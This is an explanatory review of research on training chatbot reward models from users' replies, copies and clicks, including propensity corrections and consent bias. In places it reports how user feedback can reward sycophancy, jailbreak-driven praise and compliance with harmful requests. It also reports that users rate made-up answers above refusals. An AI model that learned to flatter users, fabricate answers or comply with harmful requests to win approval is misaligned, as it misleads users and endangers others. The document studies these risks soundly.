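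Praise is weaker evidence of response quality in LMSYS than in WildChat, because the prompts that led to it were of lower quality. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where many of the users who gave praise were trying to jailbreak the model, that is, to talk it past its safety rules, and praised it to encourage it to go further. On a prompt-quality scale from 0 to 1, the prompts that led to praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random ones. WildChat users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs, and mostly brought everyday tasks. There, the prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31).

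Users push back more often when the assistant challenges their views than when it endorses them. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected 1,777 WildChat exchanges in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed something the user had stated as their own view. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement.

| The assistant | Judged correct | Judged incorrect |
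|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 19.3% pushed back | 23.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% |

The odds that users complained were about 70% higher when the assistant correctly disagreed with them than when it wrongly agreed. A reward model trained on these replies could therefore learn sycophancy, even though users never meant to reward it.

The correctness analysis was exploratory, and its labels are uncertain. After a different model relabelled 144 of the challenges, the pushback rate was 14% for correct ones and 27% for incorrect ones, so correctness may matter more than the table suggests. Nobody randomised whether the assistant agreed, so the users it challenged may have been discussing more contentious subjects. The challenges were also unusually blunt. In a random sample of 50, users pushed back only 8% to 10% of the time.

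### Training on complaints

Given these problems with praise, Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints, which they hoped would show where a model was failing. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, either with or without seeing the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen requests, and also tried KTO, a method that trains directly on single responses marked good or bad. GPT-4 scored the results on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions with follow-ups, and on a sample of WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The table shows the results for WildChat.

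| Training data | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original responses, marked by praise or complaint (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
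| Requests that drew complaints, answered with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of users' complaints in training gave the best MTBench scores but hurt both models on WildBench. Across both logs, it beat training on random requests in three of four MTBench comparisons but did worse in all four WildBench comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant. Much of the improvement over the untrained models came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, without any feedback.

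Liu and colleagues suggest that complaints may help with easy tasks but not hard ones. They also suggest that because WildBench requests spell out what the user wants, a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow them less closely. If a user asks for a packing list and then says it should have covered a baby, the training example pairs the original request with a list that includes nappies, so the model learns to add things nobody mentioned. An existing reward model preferred the complaint-based answer to the answer from scratch only 9% of the time when it saw just the original request. That rose to only 44% when it also saw the complaint, so unstated wishes were not the only problem with the rewrites. False complaints may have contributed too, given the classifier's 30% precision.

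Jin and colleagues got better results from a similar idea. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, rewrite its unsatisfactory responses using the user's next message, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They also summarised each user's past messages into a short description of their preferences. On held-out conversations, a stronger model acting as the user preferred the trained model's response to ChatGPT's original 54.9% of the time, compared with 47.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without the user's message.

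Most of this improvement depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues dropped any rewrite that Athene, an existing reward model, scored below the original, and applied other quality thresholds, some of which also used Athene's scores. Training raised the win rate by 23.4 points with filtering and by 2.5 points without it. The filter removed harmful and inconsistent feedback, but it also discarded changes users had asked for when a conventional reward model scored the result lower. The researchers also kept only the users' messages and had Llama reconstruct the assistant's side, so a complaint could refer to a mistake that was no longer there. Training on corrections raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but those corrections came from simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step in a maths solution.

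Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid both the classifier and the reward model. They compare how likely the model was to write each word before and after it sees the user's next message:

signal for a word = log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

If a word's probability falls from 40% to 10% once the model has read the complaint, the signal is log(0.1 / 0.4), or −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. In the water example, training would penalise the words after "YES". When the next message changes the subject, the signal is close to zero, so nobody has to label it neutral.

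The method improved Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on all five tests after training on about 14,000 conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers to general requests, its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on the same number of random WildChat conversations raised the win rate only to 50.7% and slightly lowered the score on hard prompts, from 14.0 to 13.4, so selecting conversations for their feedback helped. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish helpful signals from adversarial ones, so the model would learn from a jailbreaker's encouragement as readily as from a fair correction.

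### A reward model built from replies

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, WildReward, on users' replies. Their labeller sorted replies into explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. They then relabelled a neutral reply as positive if the user had expressed approval within two turns and the messages were similar in meaning, assuming that the user was content with the neutral turn as well. This added 12,310 positive examples, and the assumption was right in 18 of the 20 checked. They discarded the remaining neutral replies and kept about 186,000 examples.

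Users see one response at a time, so there are no pairs for the Bradley-Terry rule. Peng and colleagues instead numbered the four remaining categories from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction) and used ordinal regression, which respects the order of the categories without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each response the model estimates the probability that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss is

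−Σ [1(y > k) log P(y > k) + 1(y ≤ k) log(1 − P(y > k))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 plus the three probabilities. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 therefore scores 2.6, between a correction and positive engagement.

A complaint about a single answer may mean that the answer was poor, the question was hard or the user was irritable, and a reward model trained on such labels has to separate these causes. Comparing two answers to the same prompt avoids this problem because the question and the user are the same for both. However, scores from a model trained on single labels are meant to be comparable between prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores need not be.

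The next table compares the larger WildReward model with three of the eight conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers. The better answer has the more impressive style in the easy version, while the worse answer has it in the hard version.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard | PPE, human choices |
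|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 69.7% | 62.5% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 84.8% | 89.8% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.8% | 61.0% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.1% | 92.1% | 54.0% | 64.2% |

WildReward scored second-lowest of the nine models on RewardBench but highest on RM-Bench Hard. INF-ORM lost 38 points when style began to favour the wrong answer, while WildReward lost 14. Peng and colleagues explain that chatbot users tend to complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. This would fit the earlier evidence that annotators reward length and formatting. But WildReward was slightly worse than the best conventional models at predicting which answers people chose (last column).

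Peng and colleagues also used it in training, to choose the best and worst of eight sampled responses. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, raised the score to 60.4 in the same setup.

### The effect of 572 labels about refusals

Some users complain when a model correctly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to find cases where a user had objected to the refusal of a harmful or sensitive request, and corrected about 572 labels, 0.3% of the data set. They then retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model without the correction, without the 12,310 added positive examples, and with neither. The table gives its accuracy on RM-Bench pairs of a refusal and a helpful answer.

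| Training data | Harmful request, refusal is right | Harmless request, helping is right |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the added positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model scored the harmful answer above the refusal in more than seven of ten cases, so a policy trained against it would learn to comply with harmful requests. With the correction, the share of harmless requests for which the model wrongly preferred a refusal rose from 3% to 28%. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of request still rose from 63% to 81%, so the model got better at telling them apart and did not just favor refusals more often. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how often users send harmful requests and how much damage an answer would do.

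So few labels could have such a large effect because refusals are rare in these logs. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of the WildChat responses they sampled and about 2.5% in LMSYS. If most refusals in the training data were followed by an angry reply, the reward model had almost no evidence that a refusal could be good. But the size of the effect is unstable. Removing the added positives, which had no particular connection with refusals, lowered accuracy on harmful requests by 22 points with the correction in place and raised it by 11 points without it.

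Liu and colleagues' conclusion that refusals are not a major cause of negative feedback is compatible with this result. Even if refusals cause few complaints overall, most of what a reward model learns about refusals can come from complaints.

People who are asked for a judgement dislike refusals too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated direct refusals worst on every measure. How the chatbot responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found the response, while the status of the user's request explained less than 0.1%. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment in which users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. Explaining the reason raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still a low rating. Movva and colleagues found the same dislike in Chatbot Arena votes. Observing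 people instead of asking them therefore does not remove this bias, and developers have to decide separately which refusals were justified.

### Recording whether a complaint is fair

One way to make that decision is to label separately what the user felt and whether they were right. The Qwen Team (2026) did this in *The Verification Horizon* for a coding assistant used by senior software engineers at its own company. Coding suits this approach because many complaints concern something anyone can check. For example, in *SWE-chat* (2026), which collects sessions with coding agents, one user reports with a screenshot that a feature the agent claimed to have fixed is still broken.

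The Qwen pipeline covers 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's full response. A language model labels how the user felt about the previous round and quotes the words that show it. The model is instructed to keep its own view of the assistant's work out of this label and to record in a second field whether the user's evaluation was reasonable. For example, if a file is locked by another program and the user mocks the assistant for failing to read it, the feedback is negative but unreasonable. If the user glances at a faulty function and says it looks fine, the feedback is positive but unreasonable, and the instructions warn against using it as a good example.

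Excluding opening messages, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, close to the split in WildChat despite the different users. The language model used as a judge rated 98.9% of evaluations reasonable and about 0.8% of the complaints unfair. That 0.8% is between 650 and 860 labels, about as many as the refusal labels that had such a large effect on WildReward. Unfair complaints matter most when they cluster on one kind of behaviour. The figure depends on the judge's assessment of the users, and professional engineers discussing their own code probably complain more fairly than the public does.

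The team then trained a model by raising the probability of responses that users approved of, lowering the probability of those they rejected, and imitating the neutral ones. This model solved 59.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works, while a model that imitated every round solved 54.2%. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1% and 14.8%. A model that imitated all but the rejected rounds did worse than one that imitated every round, averaging 37.2% against 41.8% on three benchmarks. This may be because engineers sometimes reject an hour of mostly sound work over one wrong line.

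Software tests do not depend on what users or annotators like, so this result is some of the better evidence that complaints carry information about quality. The experiments don't show how much the fairness label contributed, because they varied how training used the complaints, not whether it discarded the unfair ones.

### How much of the judgement is the user's?

Peng and colleagues present WildReward as evidence that developers can learn reward models directly from users, without annotated pairs. But a language model, gpt-oss-120b, decided what each reply meant. The paper describes a cautious labeller that defaults to neutral without strong evidence. The full prompt, in the appendix, also lets the labeller judge the response itself when the user's message is unclear. It can then mark a good response as positive engagement and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as a rejection. In those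 cases the label comes from the model's assessment of the response, and the user has expressed no clear preference.

The paper doesn't report how many labels fell back on the labeller's own opinion, but the totals suggest there could be many. In the first sample of 10,000 replies, about one in 18 of those with any feedback was positive. The added positives enlarged the positive group by 29%, which implies a final total of nearly 55,000 positives, about three in ten training examples. The new "positive engagement" category must explain some of the rise, since it was meant to catch interested follow-up questions. The fallback to the labeller's opinion may explain some too.

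The test of whether scores are comparable between prompts has a related problem. Peng and colleagues ran it on 948 WildChat responses that their own pipeline had labelled, which favours the reward model trained on that pipeline's labels. Two of the researchers had first read the users' complaints and removed any that seemed to reflect personal preference rather than objectively poor quality. This is reasonable for measuring quality, but it discards the part of users' feedback that a developer could not get from an expert or a fact-checker.

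Public benchmarks label an answer as better because annotators or voters chose it, or because it is correct. If users preferred something that annotators undervalue, a reward model that had learned this preference would lose points. WildReward's lower RewardBench score could therefore mean that it learned less well, or that it learned a different and perhaps better idea of what people want, and the benchmark cannot distinguish the two. RM-Bench Hard is easier to interpret because its standard is closer to correctness, but WildReward's result there shows only that it is less likely to prefer a worse answer because of its style.

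The comparison also cannot show that users' replies caused that resistance. WildReward starts from Qwen3, a 2025 model, while most of the models it is compared with start from 2024 versions of Llama 3 or Gemma 2. It uses a different training objective and different prompts, and its labeller is a capable model that may be resistant to style bias. Any of these differences could have produced its higher score on RM-Bench Hard.

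A fairer experiment would keep the 186,000 responses, the starting model and the objective the same, and change only the source of the labels. One version would use the users' replies, with the fallback switched off. In another, annotators would rate the responses without seeing the replies, and in a third, gpt-oss-120b would do the same. If the third version matched the first, users would have contributed interesting requests but few judgements.

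Peng and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both found that, for the same amount of data, having more users produced a better model. In Jin and colleagues' study, data from 1,268 people worked better than a similar amount from ten. This gives user data an advantage over data from a team of 40 contractors, but the advantage could come from the variety of the users' judgements or of their questions. If it comes mostly from the questions, a developer could get much of the benefit by taking questions from the logs and paying annotators to judge the answers.

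## How can a missing click or an unequal chance of feedback be corrected for?

Most users read an answer and move on without saying what they thought of it, and if they don't copy it, that doesn't mean they disliked it. Users are also much less likely to copy some kinds of response than others, regardless of quality. Search engine researchers faced both problems long before chatbots, because a result that nobody clicks may be irrelevant or may be too far down the page for anybody to notice.

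### Clicks depend on where a result appears

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates who were using Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. In the first round, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often. Google might have put the better result first, so in a second round, with 16 usable recordings, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others. Separate judges ranked the results by how relevant they looked.

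With Google's own order, students who clicked only one of the top two results chose the first in 19 of 20 cases when the judges preferred it. When the judges preferred the second, students chose it in only 2 of 7 cases. After the researchers swapped these two results, the second was more often the better one, but in those cases it still got only 7 of 17 single clicks. These numbers are small, but they suggest that students trusted Google's order over their own reading, which the researchers call trust bias. Students also clicked less relevant results when the whole list was worse. A click therefore depends on a result's position and its neighbours, and can't serve as a rating of that result alone.

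Clicks worked better as comparisons between results. Students mostly read from the top down, so someone who clicked the third result and skipped the second had probably seen and rejected the second. Preferences inferred this way matched the judges' 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Accuracy stayed at about 80% with the swapped and reversed lists, since a student who skips the top result is no longer following the engine's order.

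This rule can only produce comparisons in which a lower result beats a higher one, so an algorithm trained on them tends to reverse the list. The rule also doesn't work well for chatbots, which usually show one response at a time and so give the user nothing to skip.

### Counting rare clicks for more

A developer can instead estimate how likely each click was and give more weight to the unlikely ones. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, start from a simple model in which people click a result if they look at it and find it relevant. If only 10% of users look at the tenth result, each click there stands for ten users who would have clicked if everybody had looked, so it counts ten times. With p for the chance of looking and r for the share of users who would find the result relevant,

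average weighted clicks = (p × r) × (1 / p) = r

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity, the chance that the user looked at the result, so that chance cancels out on average. It works for any propensity except zero, because a result that nobody sees gets no clicks to weight.

To estimate the propensities, the researchers spent a week moving each search's top result to a random position among the first 21. The result stayed the same, so if it drew 30% as many clicks in fifth place as in first, users must have looked at fifth place about 30% as often. These ratios are enough for ranking, since multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order unchanged. The researchers trained two rankers on three weeks of clicks from a search engine for scientific articles, one with the weights and one without, and tested them by mixing their results in a single list.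 Users clicked more of the weighted ranker's results in 95 searches, more of the unweighted ranker's in 60, and the same number of each in 102.

In simulations, the unweighted ranker barely improved with more clicks, just as more labels don't correct an annotator's bias. The weighted ranker kept improving, although it did worse on small data sets, where a few heavily weighted clicks can swing the result. Slightly overestimating the propensities did little harm, but underestimating the small ones could do a lot of harm, because it inflates the largest weights.

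Results from a major commercial engine are less encouraging. Baidu, the Chinese search company, released a data set of 1.2 billion search sessions, and its researchers found that four standard corrections were no better overall than using raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, doubted these experiments, partly because a random ordering of the test results scored higher than every method tested. About a fifth of the data consisted of placeholder documents, and one method had used position estimates from a software library instead of Baidu's own logs. After fixing such problems, they found clear position bias in the logs. The corrected models predicted clicks better but did not reliably rank results better according to expert ratings, and the choice of training loss and input features mattered more. This doesn't prove that the corrections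 failed, since experts and users may want different things from a search, but it does mean that predicting clicks accurately is weak evidence that a model has learned what is relevant.

### A copy needs a satisfied user who is inclined to act

Wang and colleagues write the chatbot version of the problem as

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the response satisfied the user and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the user was inclined to act on a good response, whatever they thought of this one. Y is 1 if the log records a copy. A copy means that both Y* and T were 1, while no copy means only that at least one of them was 0.

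Suppose that factual answers and casual replies each satisfy 80% of users. Half of the satisfied users copy a factual answer, but only 5% copy a casual reply. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 responses of each kind if the inclination to copy didn't depend on satisfaction.

| Group | Copied? | Factual answers | Casual replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and inclined to act | Yes | 400 | 40 |
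| Dissatisfied and inclined to act | No | 100 | 10 |
| Satisfied but not inclined to act | No | 400 | 760 |
| Dissatisfied and not inclined to act | No | 100 | 190 |

A naive reward model would treat every uncopied response as a failure, even though 760 of the 960 uncopied casual replies (79%) satisfied the user. It would learn success rates of 40% and 4% for the two kinds of response, and their scores would differ by 2.8 when they should be equal. The harm would be limited if copying depended only on the user's request, which the policy can't choose. But copying also depends on the form of the response, so a policy trained on these scores could learn to answer a remark about a bad day with a list of tips that users might copy.

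If the developer knew the propensities, inverse weighting would correct the totals. Each copied factual answer would count twice and each copied casual reply 20 times, giving 800 satisfied users for both, but the casual figure would be much less certain. With 1,000 responses of each kind, the estimated satisfaction rate would typically be off by about 12 percentage points for casual replies and 3 for factual answers.

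The developer also needs examples of bad responses, but none are labelled in the log. Statisticians call this learning from positive and unlabelled data. It arises with medical records too, where a patient without a diagnosis may have the disease but never have seen a doctor. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) gives a way to recover the negatives. The developer first counts all 960 uncopied casual replies as failures, then subtracts 19 for each of the 40 copied replies, to account for the satisfied users who presumably didn't copy the reply. That leaves 960 − 40 × 19 = 200 failures, which is the right number.

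Many older methods make the simpler assumption that every good example has the same chance of a label. In a log with equal numbers of factual answers and casual replies, users copy 27.5% of the good responses overall. Dividing each kind's copy rate by 27.5% gives a satisfaction rate of 145% for factual answers and 15% for casual replies. Both estimates are wrong, and a rate above 100% is impossible. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that developers can learn an unbiased classifier if they understand why some examples get labels, but must otherwise make further assumptions.

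### Estimating satisfaction and inclination together

Developers rarely know the propensities. Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, is meant to learn them from the same log as the reward model. One small network estimates q, the probability that a response satisfied the user, and another estimates t, the probability that the user was inclined to act. Both take as input the numbers that a language model produces from the prompt and response.

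A copied response certainly belongs to the first group in the table. An uncopied one could belong to any of the others, so ImplicitRM splits it between them according to the current estimates. The share that goes to satisfied users is

w = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

and the share that goes to users who were inclined to act is

v = t(1 − q) / (1 − qt)

With the true values for casual replies, q = 0.8 and t = 0.05, these come to 0.79 and 0.01. For copied responses, both are 1. The objective then has two parts, one for each network:

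preference loss = −[w log q + (1 − w) log(1 − q)]

propensity loss = −[v log t + (1 − v) log(1 − t)]

Training alternates between recalculating the shares and adjusting the networks to fit them. The preference network then serves as the reward model.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets of rated responses, after converting the ratings into simulated copies. They measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that a model's scores explain. The table also includes the best competing method on each data set and two versions of ImplicitRM, each missing one component.

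| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive method | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM with one component removed | 0.22 and 0.24 | 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| Full ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did much better than the naive method, but existing methods already achieved most of that improvement. One competing method had a smaller average error than ImplicitRM on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Two reduced versions of ImplicitRM both did worse than the best competitor. One assumed that users who didn't copy a response didn't like it, and the other stopped updating the propensity estimate. The two versions' scores are swapped between the paper's text and its table, so the results don't show which component matters more.

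The correction helped most when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's R² was higher than the naive method's by about 0.65 when one good response in ten led to a copy, and by about 0.10 when nine in ten did. Chat logs are probably closer to the one-in-ten case.

### What the simulated logs leave out

The researchers simulated the copies in these experiments. They called a response good if its rating was above the median for the data set, then drew the copies at random. Every good response had the same chance of being copied, whether it was a factual answer or a casual reply, and bad responses were never copied.

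So the simulation doesn't contain the selection bias that Wang and colleagues set out to correct. It fits the assumption of equal chances that they criticise in older methods, and tests only whether a method can work without reliable negatives. Accuracy fell when the propensity estimate was frozen, which they take as evidence that propensities differ between responses. In these logs, a simpler explanation is that the frozen estimate was wrong for all the responses.

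The ratings are also an imperfect substitute for users' wishes. Those in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. For PKU-SafeRLHF, the researchers used the severity of the harm in a response, so their simulated users copied only the safer responses. They then fine-tuned policies with reward models trained on that data set. The policy trained with ImplicitRM was safer than the one trained with the naive model, scoring 0.93 against 0.84 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests. This shows that a better estimate of the simulated preference leads to a better policy. But Peng and colleagues found that real users often complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, so an accurate model of what real users copy might well make a policy less safe.

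### One copy rate, many explanations

Wang and colleagues also prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from every user's true preference. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, but those probabilities come from q and t, which training is supposed to find, and the log alone may not be enough to find them. For example, each row of this table predicts that users copy 4% of casual replies.

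| Users satisfied | Users inclined to act | Copy rate | Chance that an uncopied reply satisfied its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 4% | 100% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% | 17% |
| 4% | 100% | 4% | 0% |

A good reply that users rarely copy produces the same log as a bad reply that users copy whenever it pleases them. ImplicitRM's updates don't distinguish between these cases either. If q × t already equals the copy rate, recalculating the shares gives back the same q and t, so training could stop at any pair of values with that product.

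The final estimates depend on the initial ones. Suppose the networks' only input is whether a response is factual or casual, and their initial estimates are all 50%. The updates would then divide each copy rate evenly between the two causes and settle on 63% satisfaction for factual answers and 20% for casual replies. Their scores would still differ by 1.9, compared with 2.8 for the naive model and a true difference of zero.

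Bekker and colleagues reached the general conclusion in 2018 that if any example can have any propensity, nobody can tell whether an example lacks a label because its propensity was low or because it was probably bad. They also warn against minimising a loss with the same weights as ImplicitRM's preference loss, because a model that rates everything as good gets a perfect loss of zero. ImplicitRM holds the weights fixed during each update, so its updates don't lead directly to that solution, but the first row of the table is as stable as the others.

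Click models have the same weakness. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) analyses a popular type that adds a score for a result's relevance to a score for its position. If each result only ever appears in one position, the model can raise the relevance scores of everything in that position, lower the position's score by the same amount, and still predict the same clicks. To separate the two scores, the same results, or very similar ones, must appear in different positions.

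### Evidence that could separate them

One remedy is to limit what the propensity can depend on. Bekker and colleagues suggest using fewer features for it than for judging quality, for example only the topic of a conversation and whether the response contains code. ImplicitRM has no such limit, because both of its networks receive the same description of the prompt and response. Even with a limit, the developer must know something about the overall level of satisfaction. If users copy 5% of the best casual replies, and those replies can be assumed to satisfy everybody, the propensity is 5% and a copy rate of 4% means that 80% of users were satisfied. If the best replies satisfy only half of users, the propensity is 10% and the same copy rate means that 40% were satisfied.

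Randomisation solved the problem for search but is harder to use here. A search engine can move a document from first place to fifth, but nobody can turn a casual reply into a factual answer and keep its quality the same. A developer can show the same reply with a large copy button to some users and a small one to others, and any difference in copying must come from the button. This experiment would measure the button's effect, but not how the propensities for casual replies and factual answers compare. Responses that fall between the two, such as a chatty explanation of a fact, might help to link them, as Hager and colleagues' result for similar documents suggests.

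Reading behaviour could show whether the user saw the response. The 2026 study *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* found that adding mouse and gaze features raised accuracy from 55% to 64% in predicting which of two responses a person preferred. Some participants barely read the responses they were judging. But mouse and gaze data also depend on the interface. People read the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one, and the mouse followed their eyes closely only when a response was long enough to need scrolling. Short replies produce little mouse data, just as casual replies are rarely copied, and a developer would have to correct for that too. Asking a small random sample of users whether the reply had satisfied them would give the most direct evidence.

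### People who are not in the log

All of these methods reinterpret the records a developer has. Chatbot companies commonly let people keep their conversations out of training data and often exclude business customers by default. Those users have zero propensity to appear in the data, so inverse weighting can't correct for their absence.

Suppose that 80% of users share their conversations and 57% of those users prefer answer A to answer B. If everyone who opted out prefers B, 46% of all users prefer A. If they all prefer A, the figure is 66%. We therefore can't tell from the log which answer most users prefer, and collecting more conversations from the people who share won't narrow the range.

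The developer can narrow the gap between users who share their data and those who opt out by assuming that the two groups are alike when they match on things the company knows about everyone, such as country or subscription type. If one lawyer in ten shares, each of those lawyers can count ten times. But lawyers who share may be the ones who never discuss clients with a chatbot, and counting their holiday questions ten times doesn't show how well the chatbot drafts a contract. Consent can also vary within one person, who might switch off data sharing before asking about an illness.

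An experiment with the consent request could test the assumption. Suppose the company randomly shows new users one of two honest versions, and 70% agree to the first and 80% to the second. The second sample then includes more of the reluctant users. If 60% of the first group and 57% of the second prefer A, the extra tenth of users persuaded by the second version must favour A only (0.80 × 0.57 − 0.70 × 0.60) / 0.10 = 36% of the time. If the fifth of users who refuse both versions have similar tastes to this tenth, A's true share is about 53%. This relies on everybody who accepts the first version also accepting the second, and on the wording not changing how people use the chatbot afterwards. The users who refuse both versions may also differ from those persuaded by the second.

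Asking for consent can change behaviour too. People who know that a company trains on their conversations may avoid embarrassing subjects or write more politely, much as the hospital staff used more hand sanitiser in front of an observer. A log collected with users' full knowledge is therefore a little closer to a survey than to a trace people leave unknowingly, such as worn floor tiles. This is a reason to treat the log as a partial record, but it doesn't justify collecting it secretly.

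The same selection is stronger in research data sets. WildChat's users shared their logs in exchange for free access, so the data set provides little evidence about people who would rather pay than share. The eye-tracking study needed crowdworkers who consented to webcam recording and whose equipment passed a calibration test, and the researchers later removed 24 of the 83 for poor-quality work. In the original group, 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Heavy users dominate ordinary logs in the same way unless the developer gives equal weight to each person rather than each conversation.

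Some feedback is missing because dissatisfied users have left. If 5% of the users who like a chatbot's style leave each month, and 20% of those who dislike it, a group that started evenly divided would be 74% satisfied after six months, assuming nobody joined or changed their mind. Responses would seem to please a growing share of users. To learn what the users who left wanted, a developer would need to keep the early logs and contact some of them.

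## Do people's stated wishes, ratings and behaviour agree?

If people's words and actions showed the same preferences, a developer could use whichever data was cheapest to collect. Economists call what someone says they want a stated preference, and what their choices imply they want a revealed preference. AI researchers have borrowed both terms but use "revealed" for quite different things.

People can state general priorities, such as wanting a chatbot to be accurate. They can judge particular outputs when asked, by scoring an answer or choosing between two. They can also act without being asked, for example by returning to the chatbot the next day. Annotation gives a developer judgements, while logs give mostly behaviour. Several studies that report a gap between stated and revealed preferences compare priorities with judgements, so both measures come from people answering a researcher.

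### Priorities and ratings

PRISM, one of the data sets that Ghafouri and colleagues checked for inconsistent scores, contains priorities and judgements from the same people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to test how closely the two match. Before chatting, 1,396 participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI be factual, helpful, safe, creative and so on. In each conversation, up to four models then answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer, giving 29,347 scored responses from 21 models in total. Chen and colleagues call the scores revealed preferences, but participants gave them on request, and the study contains no unprompted behaviour.

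Nearly everybody wants helpfulness, factuality and good writing, so slider scores for these attributes hardly differ between people. They averaged 90, 89 and 87. Reflecting the participant's own values had the lowest average, 54. When participants later explained why they had picked their favourite response, it averaged 67, ahead of creativity and the range of viewpoints, although people could skip the question if it didn't apply.

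To see which features went with higher ratings, the researchers compared responses to the same message, which removes differences between people and between questions. They also adjusted for which model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed when a response had one standard deviation more of a feature.

| Feature of the response | Change in rating (points out of 100) | Attribute in the survey |
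|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 | None |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 | Helpfulness |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.1 | None |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 | None |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | +1.6 | Good writing |
| Cautionary phrases | +0.05 | Safety |

Which model wrote a response and where it appeared on screen alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding text measures of the seven surveyed attributes raised this to 22.6%. Replacing those measures with five features that were not in the survey, including length, formatting and refusals, raised it to 23.1%. The five features therefore predicted ratings at least as well as measures of the attributes participants were asked to rank.

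These results don't show that people care more about length than accuracy. The text measure for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, and that count was almost unrelated to whether participants found a response factual. Length was a better predictor. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so longer ones may have told readers more. Readers may also take length as a sign of knowledge, much as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers overlooked errors in confident answers. These ratings are not enough to separate the two explanations.

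Priorities and ratings matched better when Chen and colleagues measured each model's attributes by averaging how creative, safe or factual other participants had found its responses. People who put relatively more weight on an attribute gave higher scores to models with a reputation for it. Each extra standard deviation of priority raised the attribute's weight in the ratings by 0.93 points on this measure, compared with 0.08 points with the text measures. When the researchers paired each priority with the wrong attribute, the figure was −0.06. The reputations overlap heavily, since models that people found helpful also tended to seem factual, but a smaller effect of 0.29 remained after the researchers removed general quality. People's priorities partly predicted their ratings, but they did not indicate how long an answer should be.

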